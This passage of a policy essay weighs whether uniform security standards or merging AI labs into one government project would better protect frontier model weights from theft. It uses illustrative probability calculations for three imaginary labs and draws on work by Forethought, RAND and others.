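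Identical rules for every lab would waste much of this effort. Suppose ten labs each spend $100 million a year to meet a strict standard, but only three have models better than those anyone can download. The other seven would together spend $700 million a year protecting models whose theft would give an attacker nothing new. The burden would be heaviest for small companies. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have deterred some of them from defence work, partly because they have no security staff to manage the requirements.

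RAND's tiers reduce the waste but don't remove it, because they depend on the computing power used in training. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations stays in the top tier even after open-weight models have overtaken it. The European exemption deals with this better, if someone other than the lab makes the comparison and does so separately for each dangerous skill, since a model that is unremarkable in general can still be ahead in biology.

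A lab's rank can change with its next release, so the standard should apply to each model, starting with its training run. C would then not have to protect everything it owns as if it were the most dangerous model in the world.

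## Judging whether fewer labs would be safer

A government could reduce the number of labs instead of bringing every lab up to a standard. If the least secure lab sets the level of security for all of them, one well-guarded project looks better than several companies with uneven security. Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the technology is too dangerous to leave to its present owners. Public ownership would not necessarily mean fewer labs, though, because a government could own several and keep them apart.

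*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the Forethought paper by Davidson and Hadshar that prompted the weakest-link comment, examines the idea of a merger at length. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the projects that aim at artificial general intelligence or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project trains new models from scratch. Several companies that each need a regulator's permission to train would still count as several projects. They mostly equate "Western" with American, and include Google DeepMind because most of its data centres are in the United States.

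The American government might manage this without formally taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It could do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over supplies needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people disagree about whether this would work in practice.

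### What a merger would change

Other things being equal, Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one of the labs it replaced, and close ties to the government would give it access to the best state protection.

But some kinds of exposure grow with the number of people and buildings. In the discussion under the paper, Hadshar imagined the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 because it wants to beat China.

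Suppose that our imaginary lab A has 100 employees, and that its theft probability of about 5% combines a 2% chance of a technical break-in with a 3% chance that an employee helps the thief. Suppose also that every further 100 employees add a separate 3% chance of such help. A merged project with A's practices would then have a theft probability of 11% with 300 employees and 28% with 1,000. With 1,000 employees, it would be much easier to rob than B, even though it was as careful as A.

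However, the risk of theft depends more on how many people can access the weights than on total headcount. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, agrees with Brundage that most work at a lab doesn't require this access. If only 100 people in the merged project could access the weights, its theft probability might stay close to 5%. Restricting access to the weights would do less to protect algorithmic secrets.

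Vetting is also harder on a large scale. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked all of them. According to AI Frontiers, investigators probably could not clear everyone an AI equivalent would want to hire, partly because, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China.

Large government programmes have had secrets stolen before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. The talk attributes the theft partly to the project's complexity. One case can't show whether several smaller programmes would have been more secure, but it is a reason not to assume that government control guarantees security.

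### Whether a merger would provoke attackers

Davidson and Hadshar also worry that a merger would attract more serious attacks. If the United States pooled all its efforts, China might conclude that AI matters more than anything else and try harder to steal the weights. It might also start sooner, before the new project had finished building its defences.

One commenter objected that this confuses two effects. A merged project may be a more tempting target because its model is better, but separate labs would become just as tempting once their models were as good. At any given level of capability, the commenter argued, the merged project has better security. The reply was that merging would itself be a signal, so China would try harder against the merged project than against private companies with equally good models. The commenter found this plausible but thought it would matter whether the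 government merged the labs for safety or to beat China.

It seems right to compare labs at the same level of capability, since otherwise we would blame a merger for any progress it brings. The signal a merger sends is also a real concern, but mainly with rival states. A criminal group that wants to rob a bank has no stake in a national race. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think a merger would do more to stop a dangerous capability from spreading widely than to keep it from China, which has unusual resources and the strongest reasons to persist.

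### One 50% chance or three 33% chances

Aaron Scher, another commenter on the paper, offered a numerical argument for merging. The numbers, which Scher called "obviously made up", start with a 50% chance that a hacker steals the model from a single central project. Against three labs, the hacker must divide resources and may want each model less, so Scher lowered the chance to 33% per lab. If the outcomes are independent, the hacker has a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of getting at least one model.

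Three labs are as safe as the single project, which has a 50% chance of theft, if the chance at each lab is 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. For two labs the chance at each would have to be 29%, and for five it would have to be 13%. To make three labs as safe as one, splitting the hacker's effort among them would therefore have to cut the chance at each by more than half, but in Scher's example it cuts the chance by only a third.

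The 70% figure also assumes that the hacker's chances at each lab are independent, which Scher justified by saying that the labs have different security measures. But real labs share software and suppliers. If every attack that worked at one of the three labs also worked at the others, the hacker's chance would be only 33%, and three labs would be safer than one. If no hacker could succeed at more than one lab, the chance would be 99%. We can't tell from the example which arrangement is better without knowing how much the labs' weaknesses overlap.

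Scher's second argument, which doesn't rely on invented figures, is that he expects a government project to invest in security at least as much as the average company, whereas a thief facing several companies can choose a careless one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the premise that companies differ in their security commitments. Some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment about security.

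How much this variation matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who has one attempt and can single out C succeeds 40% of the time today. If A, B and C all had their current average theft probability, that would fall to 18.3%. A persistent attacker who tries all three labs would still succeed 45.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% today, so the number of labs matters far more in that case than the differences between them. The differences matter most when the attacker has only one attempt, and a minimum standard can reduce them without a merger.

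### What a merged project has to beat

The fair comparison is between a merged project and several labs under a good standard, because a government able to merge the labs could probably enforce a standard instead. In the example, that standard lowers C's theft probability to 10%. The table gives the theft probability that a merged project must stay below to be safer.

| Attacker | Labs as they are | C improved to 10% |
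|---|---|---|
| Tries all three labs | 48.7% | 23.1% |
| Makes one attempt, at the easiest lab | 40% | 10% |

The merged project of 1,000 employees, at 28%, would be clearly safer than the present labs but less safe than those labs under the standard. The project of 300, at 11%, would be much safer than the labs under the standard against a persistent attacker, but slightly less safe against a thief with one attempt. A stricter standard that brought every lab to A's 5% would cut a persistent attacker's chance of success to 14.3%.

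These comparisons assume that the attacker makes only one attempt on the merged project, but someone with enough hackers for three operations could aim all three at it. If access stays limited, so that each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 14.3%. That is still lower than the 23.1% for the improved labs, but if the merger provoked the attacker into making six attempts, the probability would rise to 26.5%. It would take about thirteen attempts to cancel the advantage over the labs as they are now. Real attempts on one project would probably be less independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the next, so the project might withstand more attempts than this.

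Either a merger or a standard could go badly in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on merging, warns that a central project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than which one is chosen. It adds that a government competent enough to do one well could probably do the other well too. This weakens the case for merging as a way round weak regulation, because a government that can't inspect three companies properly may also fail to run one secure project.

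### How many labs a government could secure

Hadshar replied to the weakest-link comment that several projects don't have to be as secure as one project would be, as long as each is secure enough for the risks involved. Hadshar acknowledged that this threshold is hard to work out, and agreed that a single project would probably have better security. But Hadshar expected that the American government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe to SL5.

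The more projects there are, the more secure each one has to be to keep the overall risk of theft the same. If the public tolerates a 5% chance of at least one theft in a year, a single project can have a 5% risk, but five projects with independent risks can have only about 1% each.

Nobody has tested Hadshar's expectation. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. *Security*, a later talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the field was not on track even to have the option of reaching it. A merged project could not buy protection that nobody has developed, so the shortage of SL5 technology is almost as strong an argument against merging as it is against having several labs.

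The choice depends on the cost of protecting each additional lab once somebody has worked out how to protect the first. Some protections should be cheap to extend to more labs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that would hold a model's weights inside a single device with very few connections to anything else. If such a device worked, every lab could install it. Experienced security staff are harder to share, and five labs might compete for the same people.

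The US government already works with several labs at once on testing models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and has run more than 40 evaluations. But testing what models can do takes far fewer people than guarding their weights around the clock.

Protection on that scale was still a proposal in late 2026. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the government must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. The Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders President Trump named in October, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It would therefore need another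 legal basis to order a reluctant lab to reach SL4.

### Security and the balance of power

Scher also noticed that the main reason for keeping several labs makes the security problem worse. People who fear concentrated power want labs that can balance one another, which requires models of similar ability. But if the models are similar, a thief can use any of them, so the least secure lab matters most. Scher thought equal capability was a bad assumption, but adopted it because the case for several labs depends on it.

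In the example of the three imaginary labs, the any-theft probability is 14.5% while C's model is too far behind to give a thief anything new, but only B can really compete with A. If C catches up, the balance of power improves because there are three serious competitors, but the any-theft probability rises to 48.7%.

Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to the balance of power. A single project would have no Western rival able to expose its abuses or offer the public a comparable model, and its close ties to the government would make it easier for a small group to seize control. They conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, but say this is very uncertain. They might be wrong, for example, if a government could secure one project but not several.

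Even some supporters of a joint project acknowledge this drawback. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments that could eventually absorb the remaining private developers. It describes the result as an additional concentration of power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

There are also options between one project and many. A co-author of the Forethought paper later commented that two projects were probably better overall than either one or six. The risk of theft is a reason to prefer two to six. If an attacker tries every project and has an independent 10% chance of stealing from each, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with one project, 19% with two and 47% with six. Going from six projects to two removes most of the risk added by having more than one, and still leaves each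 project with a rival.

Alternatively, a central project could train the models and test their safety, while private companies adapt them and sell access. Forethought suggests this as a way to limit the project's power. If the companies work on the models remotely, the weights can stay in one place. The companies would still depend on the project, which could cut them off unless something stronger than its own policy prevented it.

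The same paper suggests making a leading lab sell some of its weights to competitors, to limit how far ahead it can get. The weights would come from models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (a measure that also accounts for better methods) as the lab's best model. This would help balance power, but each buyer would be another target for thieves. The loss of security would be small only if thieves could already download an equally good model.

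### Labs in other countries

A merger in one country does not change the security of foreign labs. Suppose that A and B are American and C is abroad. If A and B merge into a project with a 5% theft probability, the chance that a persistent attacker steals from at least one of the two remaining labs is 1 − (0.95 × 0.60), or 43%, only about six percentage points below the original 48.7%. Even if nobody could steal from the merged project, the attacker would still have a 40% chance of stealing from C.

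*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recognises this limit and says that a successful American national project would have to absorb friendly projects and block adversaries' projects. Absorbing a foreign lab needs its government's consent, and blocking one may need chip controls, sabotage or more drastic measures. China's developers would be the hardest to deal with. Theft hardly matters for those that publish their weights, but their unreleased models would remain outside any American security system.

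A merger might increase the number of labs abroad. After the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* that allies who can't rely on American AI have reason to build their own frontier systems, whatever the cost. A single project under presidential control could give them more reason to do so. In the example, one new foreign lab with a dangerous model and a 20% theft probability would raise the chance of at least one theft from 43% to 54%, which is higher than before the merger. But a frontier lab is difficult and expensive to build, and Leicht notes that middle powers have failed for years to get close.

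Including other governments in the project would deal with some of these labs but bring new risks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours such a project, centred on democratic countries. It expects more government involvement to make security better than at private companies, but notes that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. A project that included China would be harder still. A commenter on the earlier Forethought paper doubted that anyone could stop spies from carrying the joint project's results to secret national projects. The paper itself considered it very unlikely that the two governments would agree to work together.
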